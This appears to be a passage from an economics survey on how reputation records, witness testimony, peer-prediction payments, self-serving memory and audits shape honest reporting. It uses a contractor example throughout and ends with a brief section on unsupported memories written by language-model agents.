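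Pei's limit on cooperation also depends on how reliably players can edit their records. Pei extends the community result to players who don't know, when they act, whether they will be able to edit the record afterwards. With the standard payoffs, δ = 0.9 and very long lives, the proof limits cooperation to about 4.5% if erasing fails one time in a hundred, and to about 49% if it fails one time in ten. If erasing fails more than about one time in five, the proof gives no limit, so it can't rule out cooperation, but it doesn't show that players would cooperate either.

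Clients don't notice the gaps because the contractor's age is hidden from them. If a client knew that she had done 30 jobs and saw only 22 reviews, he could assume the eight missing ones were bad, just as he did with missing certificates, and she would gain nothing by erasing them. Pei argues that sites such as Yelp and Amazon don't prominently show how long a seller has been in business, so buyers can't easily make this calculation. Even if they could, many satisfied clients never write a review, and a contractor could say that this explained the gaps. As in Dye's problem of missing information, a few innocent gaps would be enough to hide many erased reviews.

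Pei's players also have sole control of their records. When the contractor deletes the review of the leaking roof, the next client has no other way to learn about the leak. The roof's owner still remembers it, but in the model he can't tell anyone.

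## Testimony about what others did

Deleting the review no longer protects the contractor if the owner of the leaking roof can warn her next clients. But a witness will tell the truth only if neither lying nor staying silent would benefit him more.

Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that a victim may gain more by keeping quiet and cheating the person he should have warned than by speaking up.

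### The victim's choice

Ann is a contractor, Bob a plasterer and Carol an electrician. Each pair gets joint jobs at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and everyone discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year. Nobody outside a pair sees when it works or what happens.

On each job, each partner chooses an effort level *a*, which lowers their own payoff by *a*² and raises the other's by *a* + *a*². If both make the same effort, each ends up with *a*. Someone who slacks while the partner works gets *a* + *a*², which is *a*² more. Since this gain from slacking grows faster with effort than the benefit of working, one can judge an arrangement by the highest effort it sustains.

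Before each job the partners talk, one after the other. Each can show or withhold hard evidence of earlier jobs but can't invent any.

Suppose first that only the victim punishes a cheat. Ann works as long as the gain from cheating Bob is no larger than the value of all their future jobs:

*a*² ≤ λ*a*/*r*, or *a* ≤ λ/*r*.

To keep the numbers simple, let λ equal *r*, so that all future jobs with one partner are worth as much as one job today. A pair on its own can then sustain an effort of 1.

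Now suppose that Bob and Carol both refuse ever to work again with someone who has cheated either of them. If everybody had to reveal everything, Ann would lose two partnerships by cheating Bob, and the three could sustain an effort of 2. In fact she can conceal what she did, and if she meets Carol before Bob does, she can cheat her too. This extra opportunity is worth λ/(*r* + 2λ), or a third, of the payoff from cheating. Ann therefore cooperates only if

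(*a* + *a*²) × 4/3 ≤ *a* + 2*a*,

which gives *a* ≤ 1.25. That is still better than pairs could manage alone, but it relies on Bob to warn Carol.

Suppose all three have been working at 1.25 when Ann cheats Bob. Bob then meets Carol and can tell she hasn't heard about it. If he tells her, neither will work with Ann again. With only their own relationship at stake, Bob and Carol can't sustain an effort above 1. Bob gets 1 today and another 1 from future jobs, for a total of 2. If he hides what happened, Carol makes the usual effort of 1.25. Bob can then slack and get 1.25 + 1.25² = 2.81, which is more than 2 even if Carol never works with him again.

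In general, writing *e* for the effort λ/*r* that a pair can sustain alone, Bob tells the truth only if

*a* + *a*² ≤ *e* + *e*².

This requires *a* ≤ *e*. Bob is willing to report Ann only if the three were working no harder than separate pairs would have, in which case his testimony adds nothing.

Bob is willing to punish Ann and doesn't fear her, but part of what kept him honest with Carol was the prospect of losing Ann as well. Once Ann is gone for good, he has less to lose by cheating Carol. He knows this, but Carol doesn't. He is therefore tempted to cheat her while she still trusts him, whereas a victim in Kandori's contagion was tempted to keep cooperating to slow the collapse.

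Ali and Miller prove that the limit holds for any number of players and for many versions of permanent exclusion, including ones where effort changes over time. They consider a player whom everyone except his current partner has cheated. If he reveals all the cheating, he and this partner can cooperate only with each other, and can sustain only as much effort as an isolated pair can. So if the partner would otherwise work harder than that, the player hides the evidence and cheats the partner. Players who could also invent evidence would have more ways to gain from lying.

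### Ways to make the victim talk

Carol could reward Bob for his warning, for instance by paying him before they start work. This may raise cooperation somewhat, but when partners are in identical positions and act alike, neither can earn more from the partnership than the most one partner could earn in any equilibrium between the two alone.

Ann and Bob could instead both make a public announcement as soon as the job is over. If Bob expects Ann to confess, he gains nothing by covering for her, and if she expects him to accuse her, she may as well confess. But both would prefer the cheating to stay secret, because each could then cheat Carol. If speaking itself makes them even slightly worse off, or if they speak in turn, both keep quiet.

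Publishing the dates of jobs works better. If Carol knows that Ann and Bob worked together last week, she can ask for evidence of how it went and assume the worst if they show none. People with good evidence will then show it, as they did with the inspector's certificates, and permanent exclusion becomes effective. This requires hard evidence about what happened on the job. If Ann and Bob can prove only the date, both will claim that the job went well even if one cheated the other, because a cheat and her victim can have the same reason to lie. Carol therefore can't take their agreement as proof.

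### Letting the cheat come back

Bob's incentives change if the others eventually readmit Ann, because he can then expect to work with her again. If he cheats Carol in the meantime, he may still be excluded when Ann returns.

In the equilibrium that Ali and Miller construct, each player has a public clock that rings at random at rate μ. When a player cheats, everyone shuns her until her clock rings, and then treats her as innocent. Innocent players always work together at the same level of effort, whether or not someone else is being shunned, so a victim loses nothing by reporting the cheat.

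The hardest case to sustain is the one in which only two innocent players are left among *n*. Without forgiveness, each is exactly indifferent between working and cheating when effort is at the pair's limit. A small chance of forgiveness then has three effects, given here in units of λμ times that effort:

- The *n* − 2 outcasts may return, and an innocent player will be able to work with them. This adds (*n* − 2)/*r*² to the value of staying innocent.
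- A player who cheats now will himself return sooner. This takes away 1/*r*².
- He may also be able to cheat returning players before they hear about him. This takes away (*n* − 2)/(*r*(*r* + 2λ)).

The total is positive when

*r* < 2λ(*n* − 3).

Innocent players then strictly prefer to work, so the community can ask for slightly more effort than a pair could sustain. The condition fails with three players. With four, it requires λ to be more than half of *r*, as it is in the example.

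The gain from forgiveness can be small. Solving for the best rate of forgiveness when λ equals *r* gives a maximum effort of about 1.01 with four players, compared with 1 under permanent exclusion, and about 1.3 with ten players. In the larger group, an outcast waits on average about five times as long as the usual gap between one pair's jobs.

The community also has to time each offender's forgiveness separately. If it forgave everybody at once, Bob could cheat Carol and return on the same day as Ann, and the same construction would be no better than leaving enforcement to each pair. With three players, Ali and Miller find an efficient equilibrium in which an offender earns readmission by working while an innocent partner slacks. They haven't extended this result to larger groups, where players may disagree about who is guilty.

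Fabrication remains a danger even when players forgive. In the main construction, only a cheat's first victim spreads the news, and the cheat shows later victims evidence that they weren't the first. If the cheat could forge this evidence, she could invent an earlier victim and keep the real first victim from spreading the news.

### Paying witnesses to agree

Most witnesses have no hard evidence to show. A client who reviews a plumber can write whatever he likes, and a website can't inspect the pipes, but it can compare his review with somebody else's. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) work out payments that make honest reviews an equilibrium.

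In their example, 80% of plumbers are good. Good plumbers give good service 90% of the time, and bad plumbers do so 15% of the time. A client with no other information therefore expects good service with probability 75%. If he gets it, his estimate of the chance that the plumber is good rises from 80% to 0.72/0.75 = 96%, and his estimate of the chance that another client got good service rises from 75% to 87%. After bad service, these estimates fall to 32% and 39%.

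The website compares two clients' reports on the same plumber. It pays each client $1.54 if both say "good", $2.62 if both say "bad", and nothing if they disagree. If the other client is honest, the expected payments are as follows.

| | Says "good" | Says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Client got good service** | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| **Client got bad service** | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Telling the truth pays a dollar more in either case, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium. The website never learns whether a report is true. The payments work because a client's own experience changes what he expects the other client to say. If the plumber offers $3 for a false "good", the website can still outbid him by more than tripling its payments.

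But the clients could also agree to say "bad" whatever happens. A client who expects the other to say "bad" gets $2.62 for doing the same and nothing for disagreeing, so this is an equilibrium as well. Always saying "good" is another equilibrium and pays $1.54. Both pay more than honesty, which averages $1.40 because the clients' experiences sometimes differ. Jurca and Faltings show that when there are two possible reports and each is compared with a single other report, at least one of these two strategies always pays more than honesty.

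The remedy is to stop rewarding perfect agreement. Even good plumbers sometimes disappoint, so unanimous reports are a little suspicious. Suppose the website compares each client's report with three others. It pays for "good" when exactly two of the others say "good", and for "bad" when exactly one of the others says "good". When the other three are unanimous, it pays nothing for agreeing with them and a tiny amount for contradicting them. If everybody always says "bad", each client now does better to say "good".

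For the plumber example, solving the conditions gives payments of about $6.30 for "good" and $12.40 for "bad". An honest client is then paid about $1.82 on average, so protection against agreed lies adds roughly 30% to the cost. Honest reporting becomes the only equilibrium in which all clients follow the same rule and don't randomise. This takes at least four clients, because the website must reward two different non-unanimous patterns among the other reports. With three clients, each has only two others, whose reports can form only one such pattern.

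No payments work if all the clients collude and can pay one another, or if one person controls all their accounts, because they can then choose whatever reports bring in the most money. Jurca and Faltings also assume that the plumber's quality is fixed, that clients start with the same beliefs and that the website knows the probabilities. The first assumption is a serious restriction for the kitchen trade. The payments rely on one client's experience to predict another's, and it predicts poorly if a contractor does careful work for well-connected clients and poor work for the rest.

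### One witness who always tells the truth

An agent may also try to shape what her witnesses see, as a job applicant tries to impress referees before they write their letters. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies a source who knows a fact and can influence what several observers see before they report on it.

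They prove that truthful reporting can be a strict equilibrium only if the source is "identifiable", meaning that she cannot produce exactly the same pattern of observations under two different facts. If a poor contractor can give her referees exactly the same impressions a good one would, no payments to her and her referees can make honesty strictly best.

A device that reports its own location illustrates the condition. Observers estimate their distance from it by how quickly it answers their messages. It can delay its answers to seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer. If three observers form a triangle around the area where the device might be, any false location inside the triangle is closer to at least one of them than the true location is, and the device can't fake that shorter distance.

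Milionis and colleagues can make truth a strict equilibrium without knowing the underlying probabilities, provided that the source is identifiable and each observer's signal changes what he expects the others to have seen. They also assume that the players are rational and risk-neutral. The players could still coordinate on a lie, as the plumber's clients could. Milionis and colleagues claim that truth becomes the only equilibrium if there is *any* positive probability that one observer is unconditionally honest, for example because the organiser runs that observer itself. Everyone else then risks being compared with an honest report.

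With the two-client payments above, a slight chance that the other client is honest wouldn't be enough to make honesty the better choice. Suppose the other client is honest with some probability and otherwise follows an agreement to always say "bad". A client who got good service prefers to say so only if that probability exceeds 72%. If the agreed lie is "good" instead, a client who got bad service prefers to say so only if the probability exceeds 61%.

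Milionis and colleagues use a different payment rule, but their short proof leaves a similar doubt. It compares a liar's payoff with what he would earn if everybody were truthful, but whether a lie is an equilibrium depends on what he would earn if he alone switched to the truth. Their rule pays observers a bonus when they all name the same fact. If the others usually name the same false one, an observer who switches to the truth will usually lose the bonus. It is therefore unclear whether a very small chance of honesty rules out every lie the observers could agree on.

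They also find that observers who collude with the source are useless, so the scheme works only if the remaining observers can identify the truth on their own. If a contractor can open extra accounts to act as her own referees, the organiser has to restrict who may join or find witnesses it has other reasons to trust.

### Telling partners what one has seen

In a long relationship, partners can reward and punish one another through their later behaviour, without an organiser to pay them. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, consider firms that agree to keep prices high but can't see one another's discounts. When a firm's sales fall, a rival may have cheated or demand may be weak. Each firm sees only its own sales, so one may suspect cheating while another doesn't. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players voluntarily tell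 one another what they have observed, and use these equilibria to prove folk theorems.

The main obstacle, as Compte (1998) explains in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, is that a player won't want to report something that triggers a sanction which also hurts him. If reporting low sales triggers a price war, a firm with low sales has a reason to say that business is fine.

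Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, describes how both papers get round this when there are at least three players. The punishment sometimes takes the form of a transfer from one player to another, and its size depends only on what the remaining players report. Suppose Ann gains 2 by cutting corners. Carol sees a bad sign 90% of the time if Ann cuts corners, and 10% of the time if she doesn't. After a bad report from Carol, everyone changes how they behave later so that Ann loses an amount *F* and Bob gains it. This deters Ann if

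(0.9 − 0.1)*F* ≥ 2,

so *F* must be at least 2.5. An honest Ann still loses 0.25 per job on average because of false alarms, but Bob receives it, so the group as a whole loses nothing.

Carol's payoff is the same whatever she reports, so honesty is a best response for her, but lying is equally good. Bob gains from a bad report about Ann, so he might offer Carol a small favour to make one. The theorems don't cover such side deals.

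Obara also describes an earlier method by Ben-Porath and Kahneman, in which at least two players see each action perfectly and are punished severely if their accounts differ. Each observer then strictly prefers to tell the truth if he expects the other to do so. As with the website's payments, the observers would also escape punishment by agreeing on the same lie.

With only two players, the only person who could receive the transfer is the witness. Compte shows that a nearly efficient outcome is still almost always possible, and that players can reduce the waste from punishment by delaying their reports. Suppose Ann's loss after a bad report now benefits nobody, so false alarms waste an average of 0.25 per job. If Bob instead reports after every second job, and Ann is punished only when both jobs looked bad, cutting corners on one job raises her chance of punishment from 1% to 9%. Ignoring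 discounting, the loss has to rise to 25 to deter her. But an honest Ann suffers it only 1% of the time, so the average waste is 0.25 for two jobs, half as much per job as before.

The delay works only if Ann can't guess Bob's observations in the meantime. If she knew that the first job had looked good, she could safely cut corners on the second. For this reason, Obara notes, Compte assumes that players' signals are essentially independent. Obara proves a folk theorem for some cases where the signals are related, and it also covers two players. A player's report there does affect his own payoff, but a lie is likely to fit poorly with the other player's report and lead to punishment.

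As Aoyagi (2005) points out, the models of Compte and of Kandori and Matsushima assume that players report publicly and simultaneously. A group that shares news through a series of private conversations doesn't meet this condition. In Ali and Miller's model, for example, Bob can hear that Carol knows nothing before he decides what to hide.

### Whether people use truthful reports

These theorems assume that players will act correctly on the reports they receive. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested this assumption in a laboratory at the University of Konstanz. They recruited 144 participants and analysed the choices of 136. Each participant played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8. Before a new game, partners could chat for two minutes.

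Players didn't see what their partners had done. After each round, the computer showed both players a signal about each of their actions, and each signal had a 20% chance of being wrong. The signals were public, so nobody could lie about them. They stood in for reports that are always truthful, so the experiment tested how people use such reports, not whether they would give them.

In one version, the signals were independent. In the other, both players received the same signal whenever they had acted alike, so different signals meant that one had cooperated and the other had defected. When one player defected against a cooperator, the signals differed 68% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperation could be an equilibrium if the continuation probability was at least 0.81 in the first version, but only 0.54 in the second. The actual probability was 0.8, so Bao and colleagues expected more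 cooperation in the second version.

The average cooperation rate was about the same with related signals (78%) as with independent ones (79%). In the last three games, cooperation fell faster over the first five rounds when the signals were related, by 19 percentage points compared with 9.

Participants used the additional information. Bao and colleagues estimate that 56% of them followed strategies based on whether the signals matched, including 40% who stopped cooperating for good after the first mismatch. With independent signals, an estimated 76% always cooperated. After cooperating and then seeing a good signal about themselves and a bad one about their partner, players cooperated again 79% of the time if the signals were independent, but only 33% if the bad signal proved that the partner had cheated.

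The chats may have raised cooperation in both versions, but the experiment can't show by how much because everyone could chat. Almost all pairs used the chats to coordinate, usually by proposing that both cooperate. The pairs hardly ever discussed what to do if the signals differed. Bao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with independent signals, in which cooperation started high after a chat and then declined steadily.

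## Misremembering one's own conduct

A contractor who has forgotten that her last restoration went badly may honestly tell clients that it went well. But she may have helped herself forget. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) treats a person at each date as a separate player. The earlier player knows what happened and can influence what the later one remembers, and the later one has to act on the memories that remain.

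The contractor can influence her memory indirectly by rereading praise, avoiding the street where the failed job stands, or throwing away the inspector's letter. Charles Darwin, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, did the opposite. He made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones.

They give three reasons why someone might want a rosier memory: thinking well of oneself is pleasant, convincing others of something is easier if one believes it, and confidence helps people start difficult work. They concentrate on the third, which makes sense only if a person's earlier and later selves disagree about what she should do. Otherwise, she would want to know the truth about her abilities so that she could choose the right work.

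### Why an earlier self would mislead a later one

Suppose the contractor learns on Monday whether her last restoration passed or failed its inspection, which were equally likely, and decides on Friday whether to take on another. Her chance of success on the new one is 0.4 if the last one failed and 0.8 if it passed. Success pays 1, and the effort has a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which she learns only on Friday.

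On Monday, she wants to take the job whenever the effort will cost less than her chance of success. On Friday, the effort is immediate and the reward is still far off, so she gives the reward a weight β below 1. She then takes the job only if the cost is below β times her believed chance of success. If β = 0.5 and she remembers a failure, she accepts costs only up to 0.2 on Friday, although on Monday she wanted to accept costs up to 0.4. If she wrongly believed on Friday that her chance was 0.8, she would make the choices she wanted on Monday.

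In the model, she can lose the memory of a failure but can't invent the memory of a pass. If she remembers nothing bad on Friday, either there was no bad news or she has forgotten it. Let *g* be the prior probability of good news and *r* the probability that she recalls bad news. She should then believe that the news was good with probability

*g* / [*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*)].

If 50 of 100 contractors failed, and those who failed remember it 20% of the time, 40 of them forget. Ninety contractors then remember no failure, and 50 of those, or 56%, passed. If those who failed remember it 90% of the time, only five forget, and the share who passed among contractors who remember no failure rises to 91%.

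If the contractor always forgets failures, she learns nothing from not remembering one, so she puts her chance of success at 0.6. The next table gives the gain from forgetting a failure, as she would judge it on Monday.

| | Friday's self trusts her memory (believes 0.8) | Friday's self knows she always forgets (believes 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 0.5** | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| **β = 0.7** | −0.006 | +0.007 |
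| **β = 0.9** | −0.050 | −0.009 |

At β = 0.5, knowing that she forgets reduces the benefit of forgetting but doesn't remove it, so the only equilibrium is to forget every failure. At β = 0.9, she needs little encouragement, and extra confidence would mostly lead her to take jobs she should refuse, so she remembers her failures in the only equilibrium.

In the case in between, there are three equilibria at β = 0.7. In the first, she trusts her memory, so forgetting a failure would make her overconfident. She therefore does better to remember it, and her trust is justified. In the second, she knows that she always forgets failures, which leaves her too doubtful to become overconfident, so she does better to forget. Suspicion of her own memory can therefore strengthen her reason to forget. In the third, she recalls five failures in six. Bénabou and Tirole prove that the same three cases arise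 more generally when forgetting is free.

### The cost of doubting good news

Forgetting failures makes the contractor worse off overall in this example. At β = 0.5, she gains 0.015 from forgetting when her last job failed. But when it passed, she can't rule out having forgotten a failure, so she turns down jobs she should take and loses 0.045. Her average payoff is 0.135, compared with 0.150 if she always remembered. She would like to commit to remembering, but once she knows she has failed, she prefers to forget. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can help by remembering the facts a person has a reason to forget.

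Self-deception can also benefit her. If the effort always reduced her payoff by 0.25, she would take the job when she thought her chance was 0.6 or 0.8, but not when she thought it was 0.4. Forgetting a failure would then lead her to take a job that she values at 0.15 on Monday, and her doubts after a pass would do no harm. In general, self-deception is more likely to benefit her when the effort is rarely at a level that would put her off if she had doubts but not if she were sure of herself.

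People may only partly allow for their own forgetting. Bénabou and Tirole represent this by multiplying (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*) in the formula by a number π between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, someone who fully allows for forgetting (π = 1) believes the news was good with probability 0.56. This rises to 0.71 at π = 0.5, and at π = 0 she is certain. Their main results hold as long as π isn't too low. A completely naive person (π = 0) could easily deceive herself and would never doubt her good news.

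### Lapses as precedents

So far the contractor has been hiding evidence about her ability. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) apply the same approach to evidence about character and use it to explain how people keep rules that nobody else enforces.

Suppose the contractor says she pressure-tests all the pipes before she closes up a wall. A day is worth 3 to her if she never starts the tests, 4 if she starts and gives up halfway, and 8.5 if she finishes, minus 2.5 for the effort of finishing. By late afternoon that effort feels larger, 4.2 if she is strong-willed and 5 if she is weak-willed. Before counting effort, finishing brings 4.5 more than giving up, so if only today mattered, she would finish if strong-willed and give up if weak-willed.

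She doesn't know whether she is strong-willed or weak-willed. She finds out in the afternoon, when she is tempted to stop, but by the next morning she can't recall how strong the temptation felt, and at best remembers what she did. In the morning she is also tempted not to start, which makes the 3 from not starting feel like 5. Starting is worth 6 if she is strong-willed and 4 if she is weak-willed, so she starts only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that she is strong-willed.

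This gives a weak-willed contractor a reason to finish today. From her present point of view, even half a test tomorrow is better than none, by 4 to 3, and with δ = 0.9 that difference is worth 0.9 now. Finishing costs her 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. But giving up hurts her confidence only if she remembers it. If she will remember a lapse with probability *r*, finishing can be a best response only if

0.9*r* ≥ 0.5,

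so *r* must be at least 0.56. Below that, a weak-willed contractor gives up every time. Value-consistent behaviour is an equilibrium for her only if she is likely enough to remember her lapses.

Her initial confidence matters too. If she thinks there is at least an even chance that she is strong-willed, and *r* is above 0.56, she always finishes. If her initial confidence is only 40%, remembering no lapse must raise it to 50%, or she won't start tomorrow. If weak-willed contractors always gave up, the discounting formula with *g* = 0.4 would put her confidence at 77% for *r* = 0.8, but only 45% for *r* = 0.2. If they always finished, remembering no lapse would leave her confidence at 40%. In equilibrium, they finish at the rate that brings her confidence to exactly 50%, which is 44% of the time if *r* is 0.6, 58% if it is 0.8 and 67% if she always remembers a lapse.

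The rule also depends on her remembering what she did but largely forgetting how strong the temptation felt. If she could recall its strength, she would know how weak her will was, and finishing today couldn't improve her opinion of herself. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people do remember pain and craving badly.

Outside control can keep people from learning about their own will. If a site manager had forced a contractor to finish today's tests, she would learn nothing about hers. If she had started out 40% confident in her will, she would still be at 40% tomorrow and wouldn't start the tests without supervision.

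Bénabou and Tirole know of no study that tests their mechanism directly, but they describe a related experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001). For each participant, the experimenters found two payments such that the participant preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the immediate choice again and explained that it would come up four more times, at ten-day intervals, and that participants could choose differently each time. A third of participants switched to the larger, later payment. When the experimenters also suggested that today's choice was the best guide to the later ones, 46% switched, although this wasn't significantly more than a third. The result suggests that people treat a choice as a precedent, but it doesn't show that they do so because they expect to remember it.

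### Excuses and diaries

A lapse during a fever is weak evidence about the contractor's will. If she can later tell real emergencies from excuses, and starts out confident enough, she can keep a flexible rule of testing every pipe except in an emergency. If she can't tell them apart, a weak-willed contractor can excuse any lapse, so the flexible rule fails and weak-willed contractors give up more often. Strong-willed ones may test pipes through a fever, although this does more harm than good, to avoid looking weak to themselves. Bénabou and Tirole see the same pattern in misers and workaholics, and point out that such people might be better off if they could forget their lapses.

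She could keep a diary instead of relying on memory, but it isn't obvious why she would write down a lapse. In the equilibrium that Bénabou and Tirole construct, she makes an entry on days when she finishes and leaves the page blank when she gives up. She later reads a blank page as a lapse, so leaving it blank doesn't hide what happened, just as withholding a certificate didn't in the inspector example.

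Suppose *r* is 0.8, she always rereads the diary, and a true entry and a convincing false one each take effort worth 0.15. A false entry isn't worth making, because something else will probably remind her of the lapse. If her initial confidence is 40%, the diary raises a weak-willed contractor's chance of finishing from 58% to 67%. Ordinary habits may serve the same purpose. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Soman (2001) in which people remembered recent spending much better if they had written down the amount or the money had left their account immediately.

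Tirole and Bénabou, in *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, suppose that people are sometimes unsure of their own "deep values" and infer them from past choices, as they do their willpower. They find that people invest more in an identity when they have little other information about what they value. The published version, *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), also explains why people may refuse even to think about certain trades. For example, a contractor may refuse to work out what she would charge to skip a safety test, because doing so would show her that she has a price.

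### When a suspicious later self still forgets

In the inspection example, a pass leaves no memory, so the contractor can't distinguish it from a forgotten failure. Hagenbach and Koessler (2021), in *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, let the earlier self record any result, good or bad. They also remove the disagreement between the two selves, so both would make the same decision if they had the same beliefs, but the contractor enjoys thinking well of her work.

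If she never forgets involuntarily, full recall can be an equilibrium because a later self who remembers nothing assumes the worst, just as contractors showed their certificates to avoid that assumption. Hagenbach and Koessler prove this for several broad classes of preferences, including those in which she values thinking well of herself in addition to her ordinary payoff. They note that full recall would also be an equilibrium in Bénabou and Tirole's earlier model if a good result could leave a memory of its own.

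Full recall breaks down when memory sometimes fails by accident, just as full disclosure did when certificates could go missing. Suppose her last job's score is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she tried to remember every score, a blank memory would leave her with an estimate of 0.5, so she would do better to forget a score of 0.49. Her opinion of the job would improve by 0.01, and any decision that is best for a score of 0.5 is almost as good for 0.49. Hagenbach and Koessler show that, under fairly general conditions, this small gain outweighs the loss from a slightly worse decision.

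If her satisfaction depends only on what she does and believes, and rises with her opinion of the job, the result is Dye's equilibrium with two differences. She is both the contractor and the client, and she forgets the scores below the cutoff instead of hiding them. If her later self naively assumed that every missing score had been forgotten by accident, she could forget every score below 0.5.

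A person may remember her worst failures if forgetting them would lead to a bad decision. Suppose she has to decide whether to bid for a job that pays her last score minus ⅓, and she gets pleasure worth a third of what she believes that score was. Her memory fails half the time even when she tries to remember. Hagenbach and Koessler's equations then imply that she forgets scores between 0.26 and 0.48 and tries to remember all the others. When she can't remember her score, she estimates it at 0.48 and bids. If it was above 0.33, bidding is the right decision, so she can flatter herself without harm. If it was between 0.26 and 0.33, she shouldn't bid, but the loss is small enough to be worth the better opinion. The loss is too large for scores below 0.26, so she tries to remember them.

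### Biased memory or strategic memory?

Researchers can more easily show that people remember their past too favourably than show why. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychological studies going back to 1950 in which people recalled their successes better than their failures. Hagenbach and Koessler cite more recent experiments. Zimmermann (2020) and Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) found that people forgot negative feedback on their performance or mistakes they had made in intelligence tests. Saucet and Villeval (2019) used dictator games, in which one person decides how to split money with another who has no say, and found that people recalled their selfish decisions differently from their altruistic ones.

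Hagenbach and Koessler interpret the evidence on feedback and mistakes as strategic forgetting. But a gap between good and bad memories could also arise if people simply think about pleasant things more often, without aiming to influence their later decisions. Participants might also remember accurately but prefer not to say so. Bénabou and Tirole themselves warn that answers to questionnaires may be meant to impress the interviewer.

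Jones and colleagues (1981) asked some people to behave in a self-deprecating way and others to show themselves off. The first group later reported lower self-esteem than before, and the second reported higher. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the task made participants rehearse one kind of memory. If so, people could bias what they later recall by choosing what to rehearse. But the researchers chose what these participants rehearsed, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do this on their own.

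Widespread overconfidence is also consistent with people correctly allowing for the bias in their own memories. In one survey, 94% of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. Suppose 30% of contractors have a good record and the rest recall their failures only 10% of the time. With the success chances used above, the average contractor has a 52% chance of success. Those who remember nothing bad apply the discounting formula and put their own chances at 53%. So 93% of contractors believe they are slightly better than average, although each has reasoned correctly from what she remembers.

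A better test would be whether the bias changes direction with the incentive. Bénabou and Tirole point out that ability can reduce the need for effort, as when a good student only has to pass an exam. Thinking well of herself then tempts her to work less, so her earlier self should want her to forget past successes. Psychologists do find people who play down their achievements, and call this defensive pessimism. If people distort their memories to motivate themselves, they should forget failures when confidence encourages effort and successes when it discourages effort, whereas if they do it only because they enjoy thinking well of themselves, they should forget failures in both cases.

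Why a contractor misremembers her own failure matters to a client who relies on her account. A penalty for lying can't deter her if she already believes her story when he asks. If she forgets strategically, a penalty for any false report, even one she believes, could still deter her earlier, while she remembers the failure and can decide whether to keep the inspector's letter. If her forgetting isn't strategic, the client needs a record that doesn't depend on her memory.

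## Audits, penalties and records that cannot be altered

A client who can't rely on the contractor's memory can send an inspector or consult a register that somebody else keeps. But both methods miss some breaches and sometimes show good work as bad. Checking also costs money, so the contractor may doubt that the client will keep checking.

### When some breaches stay hidden

Return to the landlord and the contractor, who cooperate until a breach comes to light and then defect forever. Suppose the landlord learns of cut corners with probability *q*, straight after the job, and otherwise never does. If the contractor cheats once, she gains 2 today. With probability *q* she then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. She does the job properly if

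*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

The threshold for δ is 0.5 if the landlord discovers every breach, 0.8 if the landlord discovers one in four, and 0.91 if the landlord discovers one in ten. At δ = 0.9, the landlord needs to discover only one breach in nine.

Mistakes against honest contractors do more damage. Suppose the inspector also condemns a good job with probability *e*, and the landlord and contractor treat this as a breach. Cheating now raises her chance of punishment by only *q* − *e*. She also has less to protect, because an honest contractor will probably lose the landlord's trust sooner or later anyway. Working through the same steps gives

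δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*e*).

With *q* = 0.25 and *e* = 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.87. If *q* is no more than twice *e*, no amount of patience is enough. At δ = 0.9, these errors also reduce the contractor's average payoff from 3 to 2.38. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the landlord knows that every bad report is a mistake. He still has to end the cooperation, because otherwise the contractor would have no reason to work properly.

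A client could instead charge a fine *F* for a report that an inspector finds false. If a lie is worth *G*, the contractor tells the truth when

(*q* − *e*)*F* ≥ *G*.

Large fines can make up for poor checks, but honest contractors sometimes have to pay them too. To deter a lie worth 2 with *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, the fine must be 5, and an honest contractor loses 0.5 per report on average. If *q* is only 0.2, the fine must be 20, and she loses 2 on average, as much as the lie is worth. She may then prefer not to take the job.

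### False entries that aren't lies

Some records contain many errors even though nobody set out to mislead. Software agents built on language models can't keep every past conversation in view, so they write short memories for later use. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 such memories against the earlier conversations. Nearly half lacked enough support in the passages that the agents had cited. A wider search of the conversations found support for about 60% of those, but between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. The search was limited, so it may have missed support for some of these.

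In one case, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was actively building one. An agent that later repeats this memory gives a report that is false but honest in Sobel's sense. An auditor who treated every unsupported entry as a lie would punish the agent for an error it couldn't detect.

Liu and Zhao also had language models decide which memories to store, which gives a rough idea of how *q* and *e* might compare. When one model, Qwen, was given only the cited passages, it rejected about 15% of the unsupported memories and 10% of the supported ones. With rates like these, deterring a lie worth 2 would take a fine of about 34, and an honest agent would lose 3.3 per report on average. Another model, Gemma, did better when it was given more of the history and checked each part of the claim, rejecting 41% of the unsupported memories and 6% of the supported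 ones. That would lower the fine to 5.7 and the honest agent's average loss to 0.35. These rates are for ordinary errors, and deliberate lies might be easier or harder to catch.

More thorough checking can lead a model to reject more sound memories. When Liu and Zhao had Gemma confirm four additional true details of sound memories, the share of those memories it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

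### Who makes the auditor audit?

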